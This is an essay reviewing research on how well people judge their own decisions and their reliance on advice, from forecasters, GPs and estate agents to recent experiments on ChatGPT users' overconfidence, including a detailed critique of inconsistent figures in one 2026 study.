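Weather forecasters, unlike most other professionals, state their uncertainty as a number every working day and find out within a day or so whether it rained. A forecaster who says "80 per cent" too readily can see this in their own record. Doctors seldom write down a probability, and they may never hear what happened to the patient. Even if they hear that the patient recovered, the diagnosis may still have been wrong.

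Experiments support the idea that feedback helps. In one from 1958, described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, Adams and Adams asked people to decide whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and to state their confidence. After each of five sessions, fourteen people saw how well their confidence matched their results, and their average calibration error fell by 48 per cent between the first session and the last. Six others saw only a tally of their answers, and their error rose by 36 per cent.

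People need feedback on their confidence as well as on the task. In a 1962 experiment by Oskamp, 28 psychology undergraduates read 200 personality-test profiles of hospital patients and judged whether each man was there for psychiatric or medical reasons. Half of the students then learned simple rules for classifying the profiles, and their accuracy rose from 67 to 73 per cent while their confidence stayed at 78 per cent. The other half learned how their confidence compared with their results, and their confidence fell from 78 to 74 per cent while their accuracy stayed at about 68 per cent. Both groups ended up better calibrated, but only the second did so by adjusting their confidence. A course that teaches pharmacists to spot AI errors might likewise leave their self-monitoring unchanged.

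Oskamp gave the same profiles to 21 experienced clinical psychologists and 23 trainees. Both groups were still overconfident overall, although less so than the undergraduates.

The skill also seems fairly specific. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found that people they had trained improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. Even forecasters may lose some of their calibration when the question changes. Murphy and Winkler asked two forecasters to name a likely temperature and then give the probability that the actual temperature would fall within a fixed band around it. Their probabilities were consistently too high.

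Nobody has shown that feedback made the forecasters so good. Lichtenstein and colleagues call this a natural assumption, and some history supports it. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City overestimated the chance of rain across most of the probability scale, perhaps because the public forgives a wrong forecast of rain more readily than rain that wasn't forecast. Murphy attributed the later improvement partly to the forecasters' years of experience with probabilities. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from both routine forecasts and experiments that forecasters judged such probabilities reliably.

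Knowing a subject well can make people worse at judging what they have understood. Glenberg and Epstein (1987) had students of physics and of music theory read texts from both fields, rate their understanding and answer questions. In their own field, the students with more expertise were worse at telling which texts they had understood. Glenberg and Epstein suggested that these students based their ratings on their belief that they were good at the subject, rather than on what they had taken from each text. A pharmacist might likewise be equally sure about every AI reply about medicines, because medicines are their field.

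### Comparing doctors' decisions with their explanations

A forecaster's confidence can be accurate even if the forecaster has no idea which part of the weather map produced it. To study whether people know what moves their decisions, psychologists use a method called policy capturing, or judgement analysis. They show a person many cases that differ in several facts and record the person's judgement of each. A computer then finds the weights that best reproduce those judgements:

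predicted judgement = constant + (weight 1 × fact 1) + (weight 2 × fact 2) + …

This method is called multiple linear regression. After the researchers put the facts on a common scale, a weight near 0 means that a fact made almost no difference, and a weight near +1 or −1 means that it almost entirely determined the judgement. The researchers can then ask the person how much each fact mattered and compare the answers with the weights.

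Evans, Harries and colleagues, in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, used this method in 1993 with 35 general practitioners, or family doctors, in and around Plymouth, England. Each doctor saw 130 imaginary patients on a computer, with 13 facts about each, such as cholesterol level, age, smoking and family history of heart disease. The doctor clicked on a line from 0 to 100 per cent to show how likely they were to prescribe a drug that lowers blood cholesterol. The researchers generated the facts at random and kept the correlation between any two below 0.20, because many of these facts go together in real patients, which would make it hard to tell which one the doctor was responding to.

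Immediately afterwards, an interviewer asked the doctor to rate from 0 to 10 how much each of the 13 facts had influenced those decisions. The table compares these ratings with the regression results for some of the facts.

| Fact about the patient | Doctors who said it had influenced them (of 34) | Doctors whose decisions it measurably influenced (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 |
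| Diabetes | 31 | 22 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 27 | 16 |
| Smoking | 30 | 14 |
| High blood pressure | 32 | 8 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

Of the 13 facts, the average doctor named about ten as influences, while the regression detected about four. Doctors were usually right when they said a fact had not influenced them, but their reports that a fact had influenced them, even strongly, were unreliable. They gave family history and diabetes the same median influence rating, 7 out of 10, although diabetes influenced three times as many of them.

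These counts exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a weak but real influence can fail to reach statistical significance in 130 cases. The regression also adds up the facts separately, so it might give family history a low weight if a doctor took it seriously only in younger patients. In her doctoral research, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) examined whether this mismatch could explain the doctors' poor self-insight and rejected the idea. She also found the same limit in other decisions, with about four of the 12 or 13 facts influencing doctors on average, whether they were prescribing drugs or judging a patient's risk of heart disease.

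Evans and colleagues think the doctors knew which risk factors mattered medically but could not weigh so many at once. That would explain why their accounts looked like good medicine even though their decisions did not. Nineteen doctors said they would be less likely to treat a smoker, even though smoking raises the risk of heart disease, so they were not simply giving respectable answers. Some called the drug a waste of money for someone who smoked, and others wanted to withhold it until the patient changed.

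### What the doctors did seem to know

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) describes an experiment in which 30 GPs chose which facts to reveal before deciding about each patient. The facts they chose resembled those they had rated as important, but not those that influenced their decisions. Harries found that the policies doctors stated moderately matched the policies behind their decisions, but were closer to what the doctors had chosen to look at. A doctor might open the family history for patient after patient, remember doing so and sincerely report that it mattered, even though the decisions would have been much the same without it.

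The results suggest that people can report what they paid attention to but know much less about how it affected their decisions. Harries also considered a second explanation: doctors may have an ideal of how such decisions should be made, which guides both what they look up and what they later say. She found support for both explanations, which are compatible. Doctors also agreed with one another more in their stated policies than in the policies behind their actual decisions, as one would expect if the statements drew partly on shared medical training.

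Either explanation supports the prediction that people will judge how much they relied on an AI by cues other than its actual effect on their decision. For example, a pharmacist who studies an AI's reply closely, but reaches the same verdict they would have reached without it, may report that the AI influenced them heavily.

### Estate agents and the listing price

The doctors overstated the influence of facts they thought should matter, whereas estate agents have understated the influence of a number they thought should not matter.

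Psychologists call the influence of such a number anchoring. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number it landed on, then asked for an exact estimate. The median estimate was 45 per cent among people who saw the wheel stop at 65, and 25 per cent among those who saw it stop at 10.

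Northcraft and Neale tested this outside the laboratory in 1987. Plous describes their study in the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*. Dozens of estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, spent 20 minutes looking round a house for sale. Each received a ten-page packet with the information agents normally use, including the prices of similar houses nearby. The packets were identical except for the listing price, which the researchers set either above or below the official appraised value. For a house appraised at $135,000, the agents' average estimates were as follows.

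| Listing price in the packet | Agents' estimate of the appraised value | Agents' estimate of a reasonable price to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $111,454 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $123,209 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $124,653 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $127,318 |

Researchers measure an anchor's influence on a group by dividing the difference between the average estimates by the difference between the anchors. For the appraised value, this gives (128,754 − 114,204) / (149,900 − 119,900), or about 0.49. The calculation resembles the weight of advice, except that it compares different people instead of one person's first and second answers. Raising the listing price from its lowest level, $119,900, to $129,900 added over $12,000 to the average estimate of the appraised value, while raising it another $20,000 added only about $2,000.

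When Northcraft and Neale asked the agents for their three main considerations, only about one in ten mentioned the listing price. Plous notes that some may have been unwilling to admit using a figure somebody else had supplied, but he thinks many did not know it had influenced them.

The agents may not have known that the listing price influenced them because, in every group, their average estimates were below it. An agent who saw $149,900 and valued the house at $129,000 would remember disagreeing with the price, and so would feel they had judged independently. The agent could not know that colleagues who saw $119,900 were valuing the same house about $15,000 lower. A pharmacist who halves the AI's recommended dose could make the same mistake if they would have chosen a quarter of that dose without the AI.

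Northcraft and Neale also tested students, but accounts differ on how much more willing the students were than the agents to admit that the listing price had influenced them. Kahneman, quoted in the blog post *yet more kahneman*, puts the anchoring effect at 41 per cent for the agents and 48 per cent for business students, and says the agents insisted the price had played no part. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, writes that the students admitted the influence while the agents largely denied it. An article on the New Zealand site interest.co.nz reports that 81 per cent of the agents and 63 per cent of the others denied any effect, which would mean that most of the students denied it too. The accounts agree that experience did not protect the agents from the listing price's influence and that few of them acknowledged it.

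An agent who said that the listing price played no part in their appraisal was mistaken about their own decision, whether or not it was right to use the price. Using it was arguably right, since a listing price in the real world often reflects what a seller or another agent knows. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, take the stricter view that the price should be irrelevant to an appraisal.

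*What have I just done?* reports that experiments have also found anchoring in judges and doctors working within their own expertise, even when the anchor number was plainly irrelevant. Requarth describes German legal professionals whose proposed sentences shifted with the roll of loaded dice.

Chapman and Johnson propose that an anchor brings to mind the features of a thing that fit the anchor, which helps to explain why anchoring is so hard to notice. For example, someone who sees a high price for a bus trip might picture reclining seats. In a supporting experiment by Mussweiler and Strack, people who had considered whether the average temperature in Germany was above or below a high figure were then quicker to recognise words such as "sun", while those given a low figure were quicker with words such as "snow".

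If anchoring works this way, an agent who names the large kitchen and the quiet street as reasons may be telling the truth. The agent did think about them, but might have thought about the old roof instead if the listing price had been lower. Similarly, when a pharmacist reads an AI's reassuring reply about two medicines, the reassuring facts could come to mind first. The pharmacist would remember weighing those facts and could believe the verdict was entirely their own.

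Chapman and Johnson found that anchoring weakened when they prompted people to think of ways in which the item differed from the anchor. Prompting people to think of similarities made no difference, presumably because they were already thinking of them.

### Explaining oneself by plausible theory

Nisbett and Wilson had offered a general explanation for such errors in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements. When asked for a reason, people give one that seems plausible, often drawn from ideas common in their culture. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. No shopper gave the position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked directly.

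On this account, self-reports are right only when the plausible theory behind them happens to be right. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson reported that outsiders who only heard a description of an experiment tended to name the same causes as the participants. If participants had been observing their own minds, they should have been more accurate than the outsiders.

The GPs and estate agents fit this account well, because both groups described their decisions as closer to what a good professional should do than they were. Medical training teaches that family history matters, so GPs said it had mattered. An agent's job is to value a house independently, so the agents left out the listing price when explaining their valuations.

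Smith and Miller (1978) argued that Nisbett and Wilson's test was unfair, because the experimenters could see the effect of a factor only by comparing many people, whereas each person had experienced just one version of the situation. A shopper who sees the stockings once, in one order, cannot know what a different order would have done. Smith and Miller thought it more useful to ask when people can report the causes of their behaviour than whether they ever can. Their objection to the test also applies to the estate agents, who each saw one listing price for the house. It has less force against the GP study, because each doctor judged 130 patients and could in principle have noticed a pattern.

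Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are thinking at the time or very soon afterwards. When asked why they did something, especially later, they are more likely to infer a reason than remember one. The experiment in which GPs chose what to look at is consistent with this view, since the GPs' ratings reflected what they had attended to. A pharmacist who notes "I checked the kidney function because the AI mentioned it" while reviewing may therefore give better evidence than one who estimates at the end of the day how much the AI influenced their decisions.

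Another reply is that people may know more than they can put into numbers. Scoring one's reasons out of ten is unfamiliar, and someone could do it badly while still having a good sense of how they decide. Reilly and Doherty tested this in studies published in 1989 and 1992. They used regression to estimate how much weight each student gave to each factor, then showed each student their own set of weights among other people's. Many students could pick out their own, which suggests more self-insight than their stated weights had shown.

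Recognition is an easier test, however, because a student might identify their policy from a single unusual feature, such as ignoring salary when comparing jobs, without knowing how the other weights compare. The same method gave less encouraging results with doctors. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 GPs tried to find their own policies among those of their colleagues. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than those the researchers had calculated from their decisions. Harries tested and rejected the idea that doctors have self-insight but cannot state it.

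### Treating an AI's suggestion as one more cue

Policy capturing could measure how much an AI's recommendation influences a pharmacist, because the recommendation is one more fact on the screen, alongside the patient's age, kidney function and other medicines. A researcher would need to show the pharmacist many cases, vary the recommendation independently of the other facts and calculate its weight in the pharmacist's decisions. The pharmacist would then say how much it had mattered, as the GPs did.

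Unlike asking for a first answer, this design lets the pharmacist see the AI's recommendation from the start, as in ordinary work, while the researcher can still measure its influence on that individual. It would not work well on ordinary records, though. A real AI system bases its recommendation on the patient's details, so a researcher using regression cannot easily distinguish a pharmacist who followed the AI from one who read the same details and reached the same conclusion. The researcher therefore has to include some recommendations that do not suit the patient. If these are too common or too odd, the pharmacist may stop taking the AI seriously, and the measured weight will be lower than it would be at work.

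A captured weight is also an average over many cases. If a pharmacist's weight for the AI is 0.4 and they describe its influence as slight, the researcher has reason to think the pharmacist generally underestimates that influence, but cannot tell which verdicts would have been different without the AI. The method can therefore test something like calibration, but not whether a pharmacist can identify the particular approvals they would not have given without the AI.

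The studies of GPs and estate agents also complicate the prediction that reviewers will understate their reliance, which came from students who overrated what they could produce alone while they could see the answer. If people explain their decisions by what they think ought to have influenced them, they could overstate their reliance as easily as understate it. Suppose two pharmacists rely on the AI to exactly the same extent, but one works for a company that has paid for the system and praises staff who use it, and the other works where staff take pride in independent judgement. The first may say that the AI helped a great deal and the second that it hardly mattered. Both may be sincere, but an employer who compared their answers would learn more about the two workplaces than about how much either pharmacist relied on the AI.

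## ChatGPT users estimating how well they did

The doctors and estate agents made their decisions without AI. In more recent experiments, researchers gave people ChatGPT or a similar system and asked them the pharmacist's second question, whether their answer was right. Most people overestimated how well they did, but it is harder to show that the AI caused this.

### Law-school problems with ChatGPT

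In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people in the United States 20 multiple-choice reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Each problem appeared beside a ChatGPT window running the 2024 model GPT-4o. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem, and they could click a button to copy the whole problem into the chat. They rated their confidence after each answer, and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 problems they had answered correctly with ChatGPT's help.

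Participants using ChatGPT solved 12.98 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.50, about three and a half too many. In an earlier study, 3,543 people averaged 9.45 on the same problems without help, so ChatGPT seems to have added about three and a half points. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, so the typical participant would have done slightly better by copying its answer every time.

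Participants' confidence in an answer was only a weak guide to whether it was right. On the 100-point scale, it averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same participant, the right one would have the higher confidence about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Readers do about as well when judging which of two texts they have understood better.

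Participants who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more (a correlation of 0.21) and scored no better. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with these systems. The correlation may also arise because participants rated their own knowledge in a questionnaire, and someone who rates their knowledge generously may do the same with their score.

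### The Dunning-Kruger pattern

Low scorers on a test usually overestimate themselves the most, while high scorers often underestimate themselves, a pattern psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when people used ChatGPT. This is puzzling at first sight, because their lowest-scoring group still overestimated itself the most. That group averaged 10.82 and guessed 15.34, while the highest-scoring group got 16 and guessed 17.68.

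The claim rests on a statistical model of how people arrive at their guesses:

expected score = 20 × Φ(skill)

expected guess = 20 × Φ((skill + bias) / noise)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts skill on an open-ended scale into a proportion between 0 and 1. If noise equals 1, everyone adds the same bias to their true skill. If it is above 1, guesses cluster towards the middle, and weak performers overestimate their performance by more than the shared bias would explain. Estimated noise was 1.78 for the earlier sample without AI and 1.01 for the ChatGPT users.

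A shared bias can still produce unequal errors, because high scorers have less room to overestimate. The model's bias for ChatGPT users was 0.45. When that is added to their skill, someone who scores 10.8 would guess about 14.2, which is 3.4 too high, and someone who scores 16 would guess about 18, which is 2 too high. This accounts for roughly half of the difference between the two groups. Sorting people by score probably adds to the difference, since some of the lowest group were unlucky. Fernandes and colleagues also warn that the effect's disappearance may not be good news, because ChatGPT may have made people equally skilled while leaving them equally unaware of how they did.

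### A control group without AI

In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues offered participants a 50-pence bonus for an accurate estimate, in case the first group had not tried to be accurate. The researchers also recruited their own comparison group, who worked without ChatGPT.

| Group | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate | Right answer has the higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
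| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 | 62 times in 100 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 | 61 times in 100 |

People without AI overestimated their scores just as much as ChatGPT users did. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points and estimates by 3.5, so on average its users accounted for almost all of its help. Their confidence also predicted which answers were right as well as the other group's did.

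The first study found about twice as much bias with AI as without, but it compared two samples from different studies. In the second, the model's bias was 0.63 with ChatGPT and 0.75 without, which is not a clear difference. Fernandes and colleagues still describe inflated self-assessment as a risk of using AI, but their control group suggests that people are poor at estimating their scores on these problems with or without ChatGPT. The second study did replicate the noise result, with noise of 1.13 for ChatGPT users and 1.53 for the others.

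### Giving up "I don't know"

People can avoid a mistake by declining to answer, whereas an estimate at the end of a test comes too late to prevent one. AI advice strongly affects whether they decline. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, and let participants decline to answer any question.

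In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent of the time. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the rates were 44 and 3 per cent. In the next three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last of these, which Marcoccia and colleagues call Study 4, participants saw the AI's answer without asking for it.

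| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Besides filling blanks with bad guesses, the AI group lost correct answers. When no money was at stake, 27.5 per cent of answers were correct without AI and 9.2 per cent with it, so at least 18 in every 100 of the AI group's answers would have been right without the AI.

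Only Study 2 measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. When money was at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only for someone with a better than even chance of being right, so people who were 73.5 per cent sure were acting sensibly when they answered. Their mistake was overconfidence, which in Nelson and Narens's terms is a failure of monitoring rather than control. It cost them about 38 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI.

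Money helped a little. In Study 2 it reduced the number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six, and in all three studies it raised the AI group's accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign that AI weakened it, but even with money at stake, people with AI declined far less often than people without it.

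Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. That seems too quick, since nobody told the participants it was usually wrong. When the researchers tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right, so someone used to systems like these had some reason to believe the advice. No one has tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right, in which case doing so would mostly benefit them.

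### Following faulty advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied whether the AI was right on seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known example of this kind of puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10 first. Participants could open a ChatGPT window, where hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

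In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants with access to ChatGPT opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself.

The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how much damage the AI did. Its faulty answers were mistakes that people tend to make unaided, so some of those who "followed" it would have given the same answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure. People without ChatGPT solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles, while people with it solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was faulty. Faulty advice therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about 14 per 100 puzzles. If it harmed only those who opened the chat,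 the reduction was about 27 per 100 puzzles on which someone opened it, which is still a large effect.

Having ChatGPT also raised people's overall confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent, although about half of its answers were faulty. People who happened to get more faulty answers were not significantly less confident.

In a third experiment, 450 people rated their confidence after every puzzle. They solved 74.4 per cent of the puzzles when the AI had the right answer and 37.7 per cent when it had a wrong one, but they were equally confident in both cases. Still, a confidence rating ten points higher was associated with 22 per cent higher odds of being right. Perhaps confidence reflected the difficulty of the puzzle or the person's skill, but not the quality of the AI's advice.

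Half of these participants also earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected faulty advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others, but still accepted it more than half the time. They also followed good advice slightly more often than the others. Shaw and Nave introduced the pay and the feedback together, so we can't tell which had more effect. Feedback seems the more likely cause, because it showed people that this AI made mistakes.

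### Does outside help feel like one's own knowledge?

The extra confidence may arise because people count outside help as their own knowledge. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. According to PsyPost's *Searching the internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge*, the danger is that people will overestimate their knowledge when they have no internet to consult. In *Harder Than You Think* (2021), Fisher and Oppenheimer tested the idea with other kinds of help in eight experiments with 2,440 people. Participants judged themselves more accurately when the help came after a delay, or when they had to choose to take it.

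The delay result fits the prediction that reviewers will judge their own performance more accurately if they try a question before seeing the AI's answer. Letting them choose whether to consult the AI seems to help less, since participants in the film and puzzle experiments mostly had that choice and their confidence still rose.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured people's confidence in themselves and in the AI separately, before and after each task. In their first study, 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip, and could ask for an AI-written plan. They asked for it 81 per cent of the time, more often when they were confident in the AI and less often when confident in themselves. Of the plans written with advice, 53 per cent were more than 80 per cent similar to the AI's text.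 Of the plans by people who had declined to see that text, 5 per cent were also this similar, so similarity alone does not prove reliance.

Those who had taken the advice became more confident in the AI, and those who had declined it became more confident in themselves. But people who ask for help differ from people who don't, so in a second study, with 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose who would see the AI's plan. Seeing it clearly raised confidence in the AI. People who began unsure of themselves gained a little self-confidence compared with the control group, while people who began sure lost a little, and the average did not change. The effect on self-confidence did not carry over to the next event, which everyone planned alone. Colombatto and colleagues describe the advice as boosting self-confidence, but also conclude that participants "did not fully misattribute"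 what they had learned to themselves.

Participants checked the AI's plans poorly. The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each plan. In the first study, 15 per cent of the plans written with advice included the missing step, compared with 30 per cent of those written without advice.

The law-school study contains a further test that Fernandes and colleagues do not discuss. Before starting, participants guessed that they would solve 11.64 problems without AI. Afterwards, they guessed that they would have solved 11.61. If they had been absorbing ChatGPT's ability into their picture of their own, the second number should have been higher. What rose was their opinion of ChatGPT, which they thought would solve 16.54 problems alone when asked before the task and 17.74 when asked after it. (A few impossible guesses above 20 must have inflated both averages.)

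Those figures favour a rival explanation, in which people believe that the AI is usually right and give themselves a score close to the one they expect it to get. ChatGPT actually averaged 13.65, so participants overestimated its score by about four points, roughly as much as they overestimated their own. The same estimate might well have been correct for a stronger model. If this explanation is right, people misjudge the AI's ability but may still judge their own thinking accurately.

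Fluency is another possible explanation. In Shaw and Nave's study, ChatGPT explained right and wrong answers in the same confident tone, which could be why people felt equally sure of both. But a general belief that the AI is reliable would have the same effect, and none of these experiments varied how smoothly the advice read while keeping its content the same.

### Confidence that is justified on average

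If an AI is usually right, its users should be more confident, but they can still become worse at spotting their mistakes. Suppose a pharmacist answers 20 questions alone and another 20 with an AI, then splits each set into the ten they feel surer about and the other ten.

| | Surer half | Less sure half | Average confidence | Correct overall | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Says 80%, gets 8 of 10 right | Says 40%, gets 4 of 10 right | 60% | 60% | 0.71 |
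| With AI | Says 95%, gets 9 of 10 right | Says 85%, gets 9 of 10 right | 90% | 90% | 0 |

In both cases, the pharmacist's average confidence exactly matches their accuracy, and the AI cuts errors from eight to two. But when the pharmacist worked alone, rechecking the half of the answers they were less sure of would have caught six of the eight errors. With the AI, it would catch one of the two, no better than rechecking ten answers at random.

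It is unclear whether this happens in practice. In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, resolution was the same with and without ChatGPT. In Colombatto and colleagues' first study, advice disrupted the link between people's self-confidence and the completeness of their plans, but it did not in their second study, which assigned advice at random. The best evidence that this does happen comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which confidence did not fall when the advice was wrong.

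### Overestimating a score while knowing where it came from

In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw says that he and Nave believe users often surrender "without realizing". Their experiments did not measure whether users realized it. A person can misjudge how many answers they got right and still know that they took them from ChatGPT.

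Many of the law-school participants knew they were relying on ChatGPT. When Fernandes and colleagues asked them how they had used it, 145 of the 246 described what the researchers classed as heavy reliance, such as pasting in the questions and trusting the replies blindly. Admitting this did not make them any more modest about their results, and on average they thought they had scored 16.8 when they had scored 13.0.

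On average, participants may even have given ChatGPT too much credit. They thought they had solved 16.50 problems with it and would have solved 11.61 without it, a benefit of nearly five points. Judging by the earlier sample, the actual benefit was about three and a half. This is weak evidence against the prediction that people who can see the AI's answer will understate their reliance on it. The comparison uses averages from two different samples, and a gain in score is not the same as the number of answers ChatGPT changed, since it presumably made some right answers wrong.

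A participant could also have guessed the benefit exactly without being able to name one problem on which ChatGPT had changed their mind. These experiments didn't ask participants how much the AI had influenced each answer. Studies of students, shoppers and writers have asked something closer to that.

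## Students, shoppers and writers asked how far an AI had moved them

Several experiments from 2026 compared how far an AI moved people's answers with what those people said about it afterwards. Their results differ, partly because some researchers asked people how much they had relied on the AI, while others asked how helpful it was, how influenced they felt or whether they would follow it again.

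### Students rating their reliance after every answer

Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, put the question most directly. At a university in Anhui, China, 342 undergraduates each answered 24 four-option questions about logic, data and the credibility of claims, and rated their confidence. A third of them then gave a final answer without consulting ChatGPT. The others first put the question to ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) and could ask up to two follow-up questions. Before finalising their answer, half of the ChatGPT users also had to write down their own reason for it, which part of ChatGPT's explanation rested on evidence, and what would make them reject its recommendation.

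After each question, the ChatGPT users rated four statements from 1 to 7, and Ren averaged the ratings. One statement, "I would probably have answered differently without the AI advice", is very close to the definition of reliance. Two others were that the advice had influenced the final answer and that the student had relied on ChatGPT's explanation. The remaining statement, that ChatGPT had changed the student's confidence, measures something other than reliance, since advice can make people more confident in an answer without changing it.

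Ren reports that students accepted 62.4 per cent of ChatGPT's wrong answers without the reflection questions and 39.7 per cent with them. Students' ratings of their own reliance also matched their behaviour more closely when they reflected. The correlation between these ratings and giving the same answer as ChatGPT was 0.51 with the questions and 0.24 without them. Ren concludes that students who did not reflect mainly underestimated their reliance. If the figures were sound, this would be the most direct support so far for the prediction that reviewers understate how much they rely on an AI.

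### Figures that cannot all be right

These figures do not fit together. For every 100 questions answered by students who used ChatGPT without the reflection questions, ChatGPT was right on 66 and wrong on 34. Students accepted 62.4 per cent of the wrong answers, or about 21. Ren also reports that students' final answers matched ChatGPT's 59 per cent of the time, so they must have agreed with it on about 38 of the 66 it got right.

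Each question had only one correct option, so students could answer correctly only by agreeing with ChatGPT when it was right, which gives 38 correct answers, or by rejecting its answer when it was wrong, which gives at most 13 more. At most 51 of the 100 answers could therefore be correct, but Ren reports 72. The figures for the students who reflected are inconsistent in the same way.

| Out of 100 answers | ChatGPT only | ChatGPT with reflection |
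|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT was right | 66 | 67 |
| Student agreed with ChatGPT | 59 | 47 |
| Student agreed and ChatGPT was wrong | 21 | 13 |
| Student agreed and ChatGPT was right | 38 | 34 |
| Student rejected a wrong answer | 13 | 20 |
| Most answers that could be correct | 51 | 54 |
| Correct answers Ren reports | 72 | 75 |

To get 72 answers right, the students in the first column would have had to agree with ChatGPT on at least 81 questions. By these figures, they also accepted its right answers less often than its wrong ones (57 against 62 per cent), although Ren writes that both groups usually followed correct advice. Ren's averaging of the rates across students who saw slightly different numbers of wrong answers could not explain a gap of more than 20 points.

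Ren may have mixed up agreement with ChatGPT and switching to its answer. The paper's switching rates, 58.6 and 46.8 per cent, round to the same numbers as its agreement rates. Agreement should be clearly higher, because it also includes questions on which the student and ChatGPT agreed from the start. If the agreement rates are actually switching rates, it is unclear which measure Ren compared with the students' ratings.

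Another problem with the claim that students underestimated their reliance is that it compares standard scores, which do not measure accuracy. Ren used them because a rating from 1 to 7 and a rate of agreement are on different scales. A standard score gives a student's distance above or below the average for everyone who used ChatGPT, so a score of zero means "average". If every student had rated their reliance at half its true level, the standard scores would have been the same.

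Because the two groups were equal in size, an average gap between ratings and behaviour in one group must be matched by an equal and opposite gap in the other. Ren reports gaps of −0.22 without reflection and −0.02 with it, which cannot both be right. Averages elsewhere in the paper imply gaps of about −0.12 and +0.12. Even those figures would only compare the groups with each other, so both groups could have underestimated their reliance, or both could have overestimated it.

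Correct figures would still be hard to interpret, because Ren's method counts agreement with ChatGPT as reliance, even when a student had chosen the same answer before seeing its answer. Ren had the students' first answers and could have compared the students' ratings with actual changes in their answers.

Ren also asked students to explain each result after learning whether they were right. Those who had not reflected were more likely to credit themselves for right answers and blame ChatGPT or the question for wrong ones. If that is true, people would describe the AI's part in an answer differently before and after learning the outcome, and anyone asking about reliance should take this into account. But this finding comes from the same data as the impossible accuracy figures, and none of the study's findings deserve much weight until Ren explains or corrects those figures.

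### Shoppers ranking what had helped them

Amazon shows shoppers an AI-written summary of a product's reviews before the reviews. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied how much these summaries influence people and whether people realise it. In the study, 278 people in the United States imagined that a friend had asked them to buy four products, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product, they saw a description, then the summary and four customer reviews, in either order. At each stage they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, on five-point scales. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes contradicted each other.

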